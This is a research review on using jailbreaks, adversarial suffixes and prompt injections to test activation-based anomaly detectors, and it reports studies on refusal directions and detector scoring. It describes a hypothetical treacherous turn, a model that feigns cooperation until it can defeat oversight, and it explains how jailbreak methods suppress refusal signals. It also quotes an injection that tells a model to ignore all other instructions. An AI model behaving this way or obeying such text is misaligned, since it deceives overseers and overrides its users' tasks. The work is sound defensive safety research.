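# Jailbreaks and Adversarial Prompts as Test Cases for Activation Anomaly Detectors

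## What an activation anomaly detector is meant to catch

An activation anomaly detector is a program that reads the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input, and raises an alarm when they look unlike those the network computes in ordinary use. AI safety researchers want such detectors for behaviour that is rare, dangerous and hard to recognise from outside. They worry most about a model that cooperates with its overseers until it predicts that it can act against them and get away with it. Nobody can collect examples of this, so researchers usually train a hidden misbehaviour into a model and check whether the detector finds it. They can also test a detector on an ordinary chatbot, with no special training, by giving the chatbot jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to make a model do what its developers taught it to refuse.

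A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer uses fixed weights to compute a result from the lists for that token and earlier ones, then adds the result to the token's list. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, and a detector can copy them at any layer without altering the model's answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) takes most of its activations from the "residual stream", the running total of the layers' results.

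Activations are worth reading because a model can produce the same word through different computations, and the computation it used may be visible in the middle layers when it can't be inferred from the word.

### The parts of the task

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces for reasons unlike those behind its outputs on a reference set of inputs. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, write that the task requires a model, a trusted set of inputs and an untrusted set. The model's behaviour on the trusted set is assumed to be normal. Inputs in the untrusted set may be normal or anomalous, and the detector must sort them. The person building the detector doesn't know which untrusted inputs are anomalous. With that information, the task would be ordinary supervised learning, in which a classifier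 learns the difference from examples of both kinds.

The literature on jailbreaks includes both anomaly detectors and labelled detectors. An anomaly detector learns only from trusted inputs, without any examples of what it must catch. A labelled detector learns from examples marked as benign or malicious, and is often a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) tested an early version of the task. Its quirky models were fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained "Bob". The trusted set contained only easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt. The detector had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, having seen neither. The test moved from easy to hard questions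 because, in practice, people may be able to vouch for a model's behaviour only on easy cases.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems honest, made the proposal in 2022 in Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report facts it has worked out but does not show in its output. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts extremely well what the cameras will show over the next hour. An owner could use the system to pick a security plan after which the diamond still appears on camera. But the predicted picture would be the same if a robber had swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras.

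Christiano suggests looking at the reason behind the model's prediction. Normally, the picture stays steady because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays just as steady, but now because someone studied the diamond and built an object that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation no longer applies. The strategy is therefore to use data without tampering to find the normal reason for the prediction, then check whether that reason still explains what the model predicts on each new input.

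Let *f*(*x*) be some measurable property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over the trusted inputs, *f*(*x*) varies around its average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the detector should determine how much of the gap *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the sources of variation already present in the trusted inputs and how much comes from something new.

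This is different from detecting unusual inputs. Christiano points out that a model may process a strange input in a routine way, or do something novel with an input that looks innocent. Experimenters can easily confuse the two. In the original quirky datasets, every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could score well just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore spread the two behaviours over sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names, and tested only on names absent from the trusted set. In their comparison, detection improved on one task, did not improve on the others, and got much worse on many of them.

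### Why the treacherous turn is the central case

A treacherous turn is a model's switch from cooperative to harmful behaviour once it judges that it can succeed. Christiano gives the example of a network trained to predict videos whose real goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment it starts making deliberate errors because it decides they would help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model are active in both cases, but Christiano hopes that different things drive the answers. He hopes that during training they vary with the model's beliefs about the world, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and that after the turn they vary with its strategy. According to Jenner and colleagues, a crucial part of the explanation for the model's output during an attempted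 takeover is that it now thinks it can succeed, which was never the case in training.

"Normal" here refers only to the model's behavior. In this scenario, the model is already pretending on the trusted inputs, which count as normal because of how it behaves on them, regardless of its goals. A detector could stay silent through years of feigned good behavior and still be working as intended, provided it raises an alarm when the model starts to misbehave.

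An activation anomaly detector is attractive because nobody has to describe the bad behaviour in advance. Filan (2023) introduced the idea this way in a podcast interview with Mark Xu, Christiano's collaborator at ARC. If the detector flags a treacherous turn, the overseers can shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input. Christiano concedes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if people cannot judge the flagged case after looking at it.

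A detector that flags the unusual can also raise false alarms. Suppose the training data contain no robberies, and the system stops its first robber with a clever new defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in training, and Christiano accepts that a detector might flag this defence just as it would flag a tampered camera. Under one rule he sketches, the detector can also flag familiar inputs that are harmless. If bad reasons lie behind at most 1 per cent of the safe-looking cases in the training data, then any collection of reasons that covers at least 99 per cent of them might be the full list of good ones. The detector flags an input if even one such collection fails to explain it. When a harmless reason accounts for 0.5 per cent of the cases, the remaining reasons cover 99.5 per cent without it, so the detector flags every input that depends on it. Even a perfectly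 engineered detector would therefore raise some false alarms. For treacherous turns, Christiano thinks this may be tolerable because people can examine whatever the detector flags.

### A task without an agreed definition

All of this depends on the word "reason", which nobody has defined precisely. In 2022 Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". In 2024 Jenner and colleagues reported that "anomalous mechanisms" still had no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

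A reader commenting on their post proposed a test using a hypothetical string of characters, found by automated search, that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. The test compares a sum whose answer really is 170 with a different sum followed by the string. The model would give the same output to both, presumably by different computations. Another commenter agreed, but raised the case in which the string follows a sum whose correct answer is 170. The model might then answer "170" because it added the numbers, because of the string, or through some of both. Because people do not understand how such strings work, it is hard to say whether a detector that flags this input has made a mistake.

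Experimenters work around the gap by choosing something they can measure. Johnston and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that anomalous inputs produce statistical outliers in the network's internal behaviour, and most of their detectors measure some kind of distance from the trusted examples. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not use activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record whether its error on the new input rises and falls together with its error on trusted inputs. If the errors do not move together, Keenan and colleagues infer that the trusted examples cannot explain the output. Both approaches rely on an assumption about how an unusual mechanism affects what they measure, and a detector can fail because that assumption is wrong.

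### Judging inputs singly or in batches

Experiments also differ in what data the detector has before it classifies an input. In the online setting, it is trained only on the trusted set and then classifies each new input as it arrives. In the offline setting, it also receives the whole batch of test inputs in advance. According to EleutherAI, Johnston and Belrose's research group, the offline detector's data is labeled to show which inputs are trusted and which come from the test batch, but not which test inputs are anomalous.

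Anomalies are easier to detect in a batch because many inputs that are odd in the same way form a cluster, while a single odd input may just be noise. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found that methods that evaluated whole batches (the offline setting) did better than methods that evaluated inputs one at a time (the online setting). In the later paper by Johnston and colleagues, the advantage was modest on average. They compare the offline setting to a developer who is content to catch bad behaviour gradually, collecting examples as they arise, and the online setting to one who must catch it the first time. Detecting a treacherous turn is an online problem, since a model that has to succeed only once may never produce enough examples to form a batch.

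### Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The glossary of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives an example from image recognition. An attacker tampers with the training data so that inserting a square of white pixels, the trigger, makes the model output a label of the attacker's choosing. For language models, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used just 250 doctored documents to plant a low-stakes backdoor that makes the model output gibberish after a trigger string appears in its input (InfoQ, 2025). In a quirky model, the trigger is the name Bob. The trigger for a treacherous turn is whatever convinces the model that it has a chance to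 defect, and nobody plants it.

NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so the term includes failed attacks. The outcome also matters when testing detectors, so it helps to distinguish jailbreak attempts from successful jailbreaks. For example, a bank's chatbot might be trained to refuse requests for rude limericks about the bank. If a customer tells it to play a pirate poet with no manners and recite one, that prompt is a jailbreak attempt. If the chatbot declines, it has behaved as it was trained to. If it recites the limerick, the prompt is a successful jailbreak. Attempts that share a method form an attack family. Role-play prompts like this one are one family, and prompts that end in machine-generated strings of characters are another.

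Prompt injection is text in a model's input that is meant to replace the task its user gave it. NIST traces the weakness to joining untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about gardening that contains an instruction to write a pancake recipe instead. Safety training doesn't forbid recipes, so the assistant would break no content rule by writing one, but it would be carrying out a stranger's task instead of the user's.

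### Scoring a detector on ten inputs

A detector usually gives each input a score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. Suppose it scores ten inputs, and the experimenter knows that five are anomalous and five normal:

| Score | Input |
|---|---|
| 10 | anomalous |
| 9 | anomalous |
| 8 | normal |
| 7 | anomalous |
| 6 | anomalous |
| 5 | normal |
| 4 | normal |
| 3 | anomalous |
| 2 | normal |
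| 1 | normal |

To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold. If the detector flags every input that scores 6 or more, it catches four of the five anomalies, a true-positive rate of 80 per cent, and wrongly flags one of the five normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 9 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but also lowers the true-positive rate to 40 per cent. At a threshold of 3, the detector catches all five anomalies but wrongly flags three of the five normal inputs.

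AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic" curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. The anomalies at 10 and 9 each outscore all five normal inputs, those at 7 and 6 outscore four each, and the one at 3 outscores two. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is also 0.80. AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one. Where normal inputs vastly outnumber anomalies, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false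 alarms than real ones.

### Testing without the real thing

To compute any of these figures, an experimenter must already know which inputs are anomalous, and no collection of known treacherous turns exists. Keenan and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings, and so they use backdoors as a reproducible testbed. The backdoors serve as a proxy that people can test now to predict a detector's performance on cases they cannot test.

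Christiano recommended backdoors as test cases because they give a model two plainly different mechanisms, make it easy to tell whether a detector has worked, and can exist in even very tiny models. He also suggested a harder version, in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. But he thought backdoors were much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately wanted a detector to make.

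Jenner and colleagues warn that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to find out. They suggest running detectors on many different benchmarks and deliberately attacking the detectors, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. They also have a specific doubt about backdoors as a proxy, because someone has explicitly trained a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without such training. Adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model go wrong, might be closer to the real case in that respect. Jailbreaks share this advantage, because developers train their models to refuse them.

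## Whether a jailbroken model is acting for unusual reasons

Jailbreaks can test a mechanistic anomaly detector only if a jailbroken model really does act for unusual reasons. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.
2. In a successful jailbreak, the model complies with one.
3. It complies through a mechanism that is not at work on the trusted set.
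4. Nobody planted that mechanism.

A successful jailbreak would then be a mechanistic anomaly that arose by accident. Most of the doubts concern the mechanism, which, unlike refusal or compliance, can't be checked by reading the model's replies.

### Refusal and compliance

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of the requests and Claude answered none. Wei and colleagues then tried about thirty attacks, and at least one worked for every request on each model.

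A single jailbreak attempt usually fails. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,800 attempts on five small open models. The median method succeeded 2 to 26 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

A model that doesn't refuse a request may still not have complied with it. Wei and colleagues put replies that were off topic, or that showed the model had not understood, in a separate group. When they wrote the requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 62 per cent of GPT-4's replies and 91 per cent of Claude's fell into that group. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, dropped one attack from their tests on a Qwen model after they read the replies and found that the model often just repeated the question. Their automatic graders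 had counted 86 per cent of the attempts with that attack as successes. An experimenter who doesn't check for confused replies will label them as anomalies.

### The forced answer of 170

The string that forces the answer "170", from the comments on *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, is one of the clearest proposed cases of an unusual mechanism. The model answers 170 both to 90 + 80 on its own and to 12 + 5 followed by the string. Changing the 80 to 81 changes the first answer to 171, but changing the 5 to 6 leaves the second at 170. The person who replied in the thread accepts the case as anomalous because the output doesn't vary with the sum.

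The same check does not resolve the ambiguous case, in which the string follows 90 + 80. Changing a number would show that the string can override addition, but not how much the string contributed to the answer on this input. Wrong answers are more clearly unusual, but according to the reply, they may also be much easier to detect.

A jailbreak is like a wrong answer if the model refuses the request without the attack but answers it with the attack attached. Cases where the model would have answered anyway are ambiguous, like the correct 170. An experimenter can remove them by first running every request without the attack. Ball and colleagues did this, and excluded from their main experiments any request that a model failed to refuse.

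This filter shows that the attack changed the output, but not that the change came about in an unusual way. Replacing 80 with 81 in an addition problem also changes the output, even though the model still does ordinary addition.

### Compliance as a product of training

A jailbroken model's behavior may simply come from another part of its training. Wei and colleagues propose two ways safety training fails, and both support this explanation.

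Wei and colleagues attribute some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. If a prompt tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement, the model complies because the instruction is harmless. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request. This worked for 22 per cent of the requests on GPT-4, and for 6 per cent when the required opening was changed to "Hello!".

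The other failure is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers a far wider range of text than its safety training, so it may be able to read a request in a form it was never taught to refuse. For example, GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the harmful requests when they were written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 per cent, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. When a jailbreak of this kind works, the model never starts to refuse, so there is no refusal to override.

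On one reading, the argument fails because a jailbroken model is acting for its usual reasons. A model follows instructions on almost every trusted input, and it may answer an encoded harmful request with the same computation it uses for an encoded request for a recipe. Christiano's test depends on how much of a change in output comes from sources of variation already present in the trusted inputs, and the influence of instructions is one of those sources.

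The other reading is much stronger when the trusted set includes harmful requests that the model refused. If the set contains only harmless requests, "the user asked" is enough to explain why the model complies. With refusals included, the explanation also needs something like "and the request was harmless", which is false for a successful jailbreak. Without an agreed definition of a mechanism, nobody can show that either reading is correct.

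This supports the premise that nobody planted the mechanism. Developers taught the model each of the competing objectives, but none of them wanted the failure, and Wei and colleagues argue that it may be inherent in existing safety training methods.

Their account is still a hypothesis. They couldn't look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and says the causes are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalization and proposes that attacks a model withstands individually may succeed when combined, because the combination lies outside its safety training.

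### What happens to the refusal signal

Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can read their activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the more closely an input's activations align with it, the stronger the refusal signal. In 13 open chat models, erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

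They then tested an adversarial suffix, a machine-generated string added to the end of a request, on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal signal was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests.

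A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the suffix can change only what the model computes after reading the request. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal signal. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. On a plain harmful request, these heads draw mainly on the request, but when the suffix is added, they draw on the suffix instead. The random string did not have the same effect, so this is good evidence for a changed mechanism, though it comes from one small model and one suffix.

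The refusal signal at the end of a successful jailbreak resembles the signal on a harmless request, so a detector that measured only this signal would miss the jailbreak. Any anomaly has to appear elsewhere, such as in the attention patterns of the heads or in a mismatch between the refusal signal and another.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a candidate for such a mismatch. It compares a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed formatting that follows. In three open models, harmful requests that the model answered looked like other harmful requests at the first position and like accepted harmless ones at the second. The paper derives a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

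To check that the directions differ in their effects, they asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, so the right answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation in two other models by a different method, with the harm-related features feeding into the refusal-related ones.

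In Zhao and colleagues' tests of successful jailbreaks, suffixes and ready-made prompt templates generally weakened the refusal signal, and in some cases left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A high harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal could reasonably be described as an unusual reason for complying, but it isn't specific to jailbreaks. It also appears in ordinary lapses of safety training, as when the models in the paper's comparison of positions answered harmful requests that contained no attack.

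Nor do all jailbreaks produce it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals on successful attacks of three sorts, mainly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model to play | present | suppressed |
| Reworded request | suppressed | present |
| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed |

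Along the two directions, the prompts disguised as code were close to benign ones. Either the model processes them in an ordinary way, as mismatched generalization would suggest, or the unusual part lies outside those two directions.

Once the model began to write, both signals returned, strongly for the persona and the reworded requests and moderately for the code, but too late to stop the answer. For some attacks, then, the evidence for an anomaly is stronger during the reply than at the end of the prompt, and a detector that must act before the first word can't use that later evidence.

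Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites later work that identified several independent refusal directions. If so, a weakened signal along one of them is only part of what changes.

### One mechanism or many

The two largest studies of whether all attack families work in the same way reach nearly opposite conclusions. If the families did work in the same way, researchers could study one and expect the findings to hold for the rest.

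Ball and colleagues assembled 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they ran requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in activations at the end of the instruction to get a "jailbreak vector". They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, every pair of vectors had a positive similarity, with averages between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors, one from translating requests into Italian (which did not jailbreak the models) and one for happiness, were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

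They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted the vectors from the model's activations while it ran, using vectors from other types as well as its own. Before this step, all of these attempts succeeded. Afterwards, the average success rates were:

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same, with the harmfulness direction removed from the vector | Random vector subtracted |
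|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

A vector taken from one jailbreak family could almost always undo the others. Much of the effect depended on the harmfulness direction, except in the MPT model, where removing it made hardly any difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that weakening the harmfulness signal is a central mechanism in almost all the models, but not the only mechanism. The size of the drop in the signal also did not track how often an attack succeeded. Poetry-style requests lowered the signal more than most attacks, yet they worked only 33 per cent of the time on Vicuna 13B.

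The subtraction results show that different jailbreaks share a remedy more clearly than they show a shared cause. Arditi and colleagues could make a model refuse almost anything by adding one direction to its activations. A jailbreak vector points away from harmfulness in most of these models, so subtracting it may push the model towards refusing, whatever the attack had done. On the Qwen model, where the subtraction worked best, it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

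It is also unclear whether the "harmfulness" direction measures harmfulness. Ball and colleagues validated their direction by showing that it makes a model refuse harmless questions, but Zhao and colleagues found that a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction can each cause such refusals.

Kirch and colleagues instead tested whether a probe could predict from the prompt's activations whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirch, Field and Casper used one model, Gemma 7B, and balanced the data so that half the attempts succeeded. On attack methods that also appeared in the training data, a linear probe (which takes a weighted sum of the activations) was right 93 per cent of the time, and a small neural network 87 per cent. When they left one method out of the training data and tested on that method alone, average accuracy fell to 64 per cent for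 the linear probe and 59 per cent for the network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The later version repeated the test on five models. The probes' accuracy on methods used in training was above 80 per cent in three models and at least 70 per cent in the other two. On methods left out of training, their accuracy was typically below 70 per cent on average and often worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, where the probes did consistently better.

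Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods succeed through different nonlinear features of the prompt, meaning features that no weighted sum of activations captures. The accuracies support the claim that the features differ better than the claim that they are nonlinear, since the linear probe did better than the neural network probe on Gemma, on both familiar and unfamiliar methods. The five-model version of the paper offers some support for nonlinearity, because the nonlinear probes transferred better than the linear ones from one layer of a model to another.

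The two findings are compatible. Ball and colleagues compared the same request with and without an attack, so they measured what the attack adds. Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. Many families of attacks could push a model in roughly the same direction while the details that decide success vary by family. A probe will learn whatever separates its training examples, including details specific to one family.

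The disagreement matters less for an anomaly detector than for a detector trained on labelled examples. An anomaly detector can work as long as each jailbreak differs from the trusted set, even if jailbreaks don't resemble each other. Neither study measured that difference. If Kirch and colleagues are right, however, success on one family of jailbreaks is weak evidence of success on another, so a detector's results should be reported separately for each family.

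### Attacks that the model met in training

Developers now train their models on jailbreak attempts, which makes it less clear what counts as normal for a model. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appeared to have trained to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed, including one that succeeded on 75 per cent of requests to GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format. Other kinds of attack still worked on it.

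For that model, a role-play attempt is a familiar input with a well-practised response. If the trusted set contains only everyday questions, a detector may still flag the attempt because of that gap in the trusted set. The experimenter usually can't tell how large the gap is, because companies rarely publish their safety training data.

The obvious fix is to add refused jailbreak attempts to the trusted set. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that the trusted data for a scheming model would just be the normal training data, so this fix also brings the test closer to the case that matters. Successful jailbreaks would still fall outside the trusted set, because safety training uses jailbreak attempts to teach the model to refuse them. But the task becomes harder, because the detector can no longer rely on the prompt looking like an attack and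 has to detect that the model is complying.

### Attempts that the model refuses

A model that refuses a jailbreak attempt is doing what its developers trained it to do, presumably through its usual internal process. In the suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues, the closest case to a failed attempt is a harmful request with a random string attached, where the refusal signal stayed about as high as it was for the request alone. A detector that does not flag such an input is correct.

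Failed jailbreak attempts can still produce unusual activations. Kirch and colleagues found that prompts cluster by attack method in Gemma's activations, so the activations contain some trace of the wording that a detector could pick up. Experiments need to separate successful attacks from failed ones to test whether detectors respond to this trace or to the changed mechanism.

The choice of trusted set can even reverse the scores. If the set contains only harmless requests and the detector relies on the refusal signal, it would flag the attempts that the model refuses and miss the suffix attack that succeeds. This is because the refusal signal is high on the refused attempts but low on both the successful attack and harmless requests.

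Counting every attempt as an anomaly also understates the performance of a detector that works as intended. Suppose a jailbreak method succeeds in 40 of 1,000 attempts, a rate of 4 per cent, which is the median for two of the five models that Kirch and colleagues tested. Suppose also that a detector ranks all 40 successful attempts above every normal input, and ranks the 960 refused attempts no higher or lower than normal inputs on average. It has found every case in which the model's behaviour changed. But if the benchmark labels all 1,000 attempts as anomalous, the detector's AUROC is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52, barely better than guessing.

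## Detectors fitted only to normal inputs

An anomaly detector has to be ready before its builder has seen any attacks. The builder runs the model on the trusted set, records some of the activations and fits a summary of how they usually look. For each new input, the detector records the same activations and scores how badly they fit the summary. The builder also uses trusted inputs to set the score above which the detector raises an alarm. If the builder sets aside 1,000 of them and picks the score that 50 of them exceed, about 5 per cent of later normal inputs will raise an alarm, provided they resemble the trusted ones. The builder cannot use trusted inputs to estimate how many attacks the detector will catch.

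### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score would be the ordinary distance between the new activations and the trusted average. That treats all activations alike, although some vary a great deal from one normal input to the next and others hardly at all. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

Here *x* is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average of such lists over the trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. If the activations are uncorrelated, the formula squares each activation's difference from its average, divides by that activation's variance, adds the results and takes the square root.

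Suppose a detector reads two uncorrelated activations, which have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25 on normal inputs. The point (4, 0) scores √(4²/4) = 2, and the point (0, 2) scores √(2²/0.25) = 4. The second point is half as far from the mean but scores twice as high because normal inputs vary less in that direction.

The score also depends on how the activations correlate. If two activations each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and (1, −1) scores about 3.16. The second point scores higher because the two activations normally rise and fall together, although each value is ordinary on its own.

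Mahalanobis distance treats normal inputs as a single cluster. A trusted set that mixes arithmetic with poetry may form two clusters, with the average in the empty space between them. An input that lands in this gap would get a low anomaly score.

Local outlier factor avoids this problem by using only the trusted inputs near the new input. It finds the nearest ones, often 20, and compares their distance from the new input with their distance from their own neighbours. If the new input is about 3 units from its neighbours and they are about 1 unit from theirs, the score is about 3. A score near 1 is normal. The full formula sets a minimum for each distance so that a few near-identical trusted inputs don't distort the result.

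Each tree in an isolation forest picks an activation at random, cuts its range at a random value, and repeats this on each side until it has separated the trusted inputs or reached a set depth. The forest scores a new input by the number of cuts it takes to reach the end of a branch, averaged over many trees, and fewer cuts mean a more anomalous input. Suppose the trusted values of one activation are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. For a new input at 19, there is a 15 in 19 chance that the first cut falls between 4 and 19, which leaves the input on a branch with only the 20. An input at 2.5 usually needs more cuts. But a tree built from trusted inputs never cuts outside their range, so an input at 1,000 follows the same branches as the 20 and gets the same score as an input at 21.

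The last score measures the part of an input's activations that normal variation can't account for. The builder finds the few directions in which trusted activations vary most, and these define a subspace. The detector subtracts the part of the new activations that lies in this subspace and measures the length of the rest, called the residual. In the first example above, the horizontal direction accounts for 4/4.25, or 94 per cent, of the variance. If the subspace is that direction alone, (4, 0) leaves a residual of 0 and (0, 2) leaves a residual of 2. But (400, 0) also leaves a residual of 0, so the detector would miss an attack that pushed the activations very far in a familiar direction.

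These formulas are not specific to attacks on chatbots, and researchers have used the same kinds of score on quirky models and image classifiers. The results depend heavily on which numbers the detector takes as input.

### Prompt injection and the tuned lens

An early test on adversarial prompts used the model's prediction as it developed across layers instead of its raw activations. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) built on the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into next-token probabilities in the same way the model converts its final ones. This gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

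This works poorly on some models, because a middle layer may encode information differently from the final one. The tuned lens therefore adds a correction for each layer. It multiplies the layer's activations *h* by a matrix *A* and adds a vector *b* before the conversion:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

Belrose and colleagues trained *A* and *b* to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The training needs ordinary text but no labels. Applying the lens to every layer gives a series of predictions called the prediction trajectory, which tends to settle smoothly on the final prediction.

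Earlier research had found that when a prompt contained wrong worked examples, predictions from a model's earlier layers were often more accurate than its final ones. Belrose and colleagues took this as a sign that anomalous inputs might have unusual trajectories of predictions across layers. They ran Pythia 12B, an open model with no safety training, on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a prompt injection. The injection told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a wrong answer, chosen at random for each question.

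They recorded the log probability of every possible answer at each layer and joined these numbers into one list per prompt. In a model with 36 layers, a question with four options gives 144 numbers, far fewer than the thousands of activations in a single layer. They fitted an isolation forest and a local outlier factor detector to lists from clean prompts only, then tested both on a held-out mixture of clean and injected prompts. If the fitting data had included injected prompts, the detectors might have learned the peculiarities of this one attack.

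The table gives AUROC for both lenses with local outlier factor, and for a baseline that applies a modified Mahalanobis distance to the middle layer's raw activations. The last column shows how much the injection damaged the model's answers. For MC TACO, it gives an F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases the model found with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance baseline | Accuracy, clean → injected |
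|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67% → 0% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QNLI (question and sentence) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 61% → 7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 83% → 49% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 44% → 25% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 73% → 32% |
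| MC TACO (common sense about time) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| SciQ (science) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 96% → 63% |

The tuned lens detector and the baseline, which needs no lens, were both perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks. The baseline did better on MC TACO and SciQ, and clearly worse only on ARC-Challenge. The logit lens looks weak here partly because of the choice of score. With an isolation forest, it reached 0.78 to 0.95 on those five tasks.

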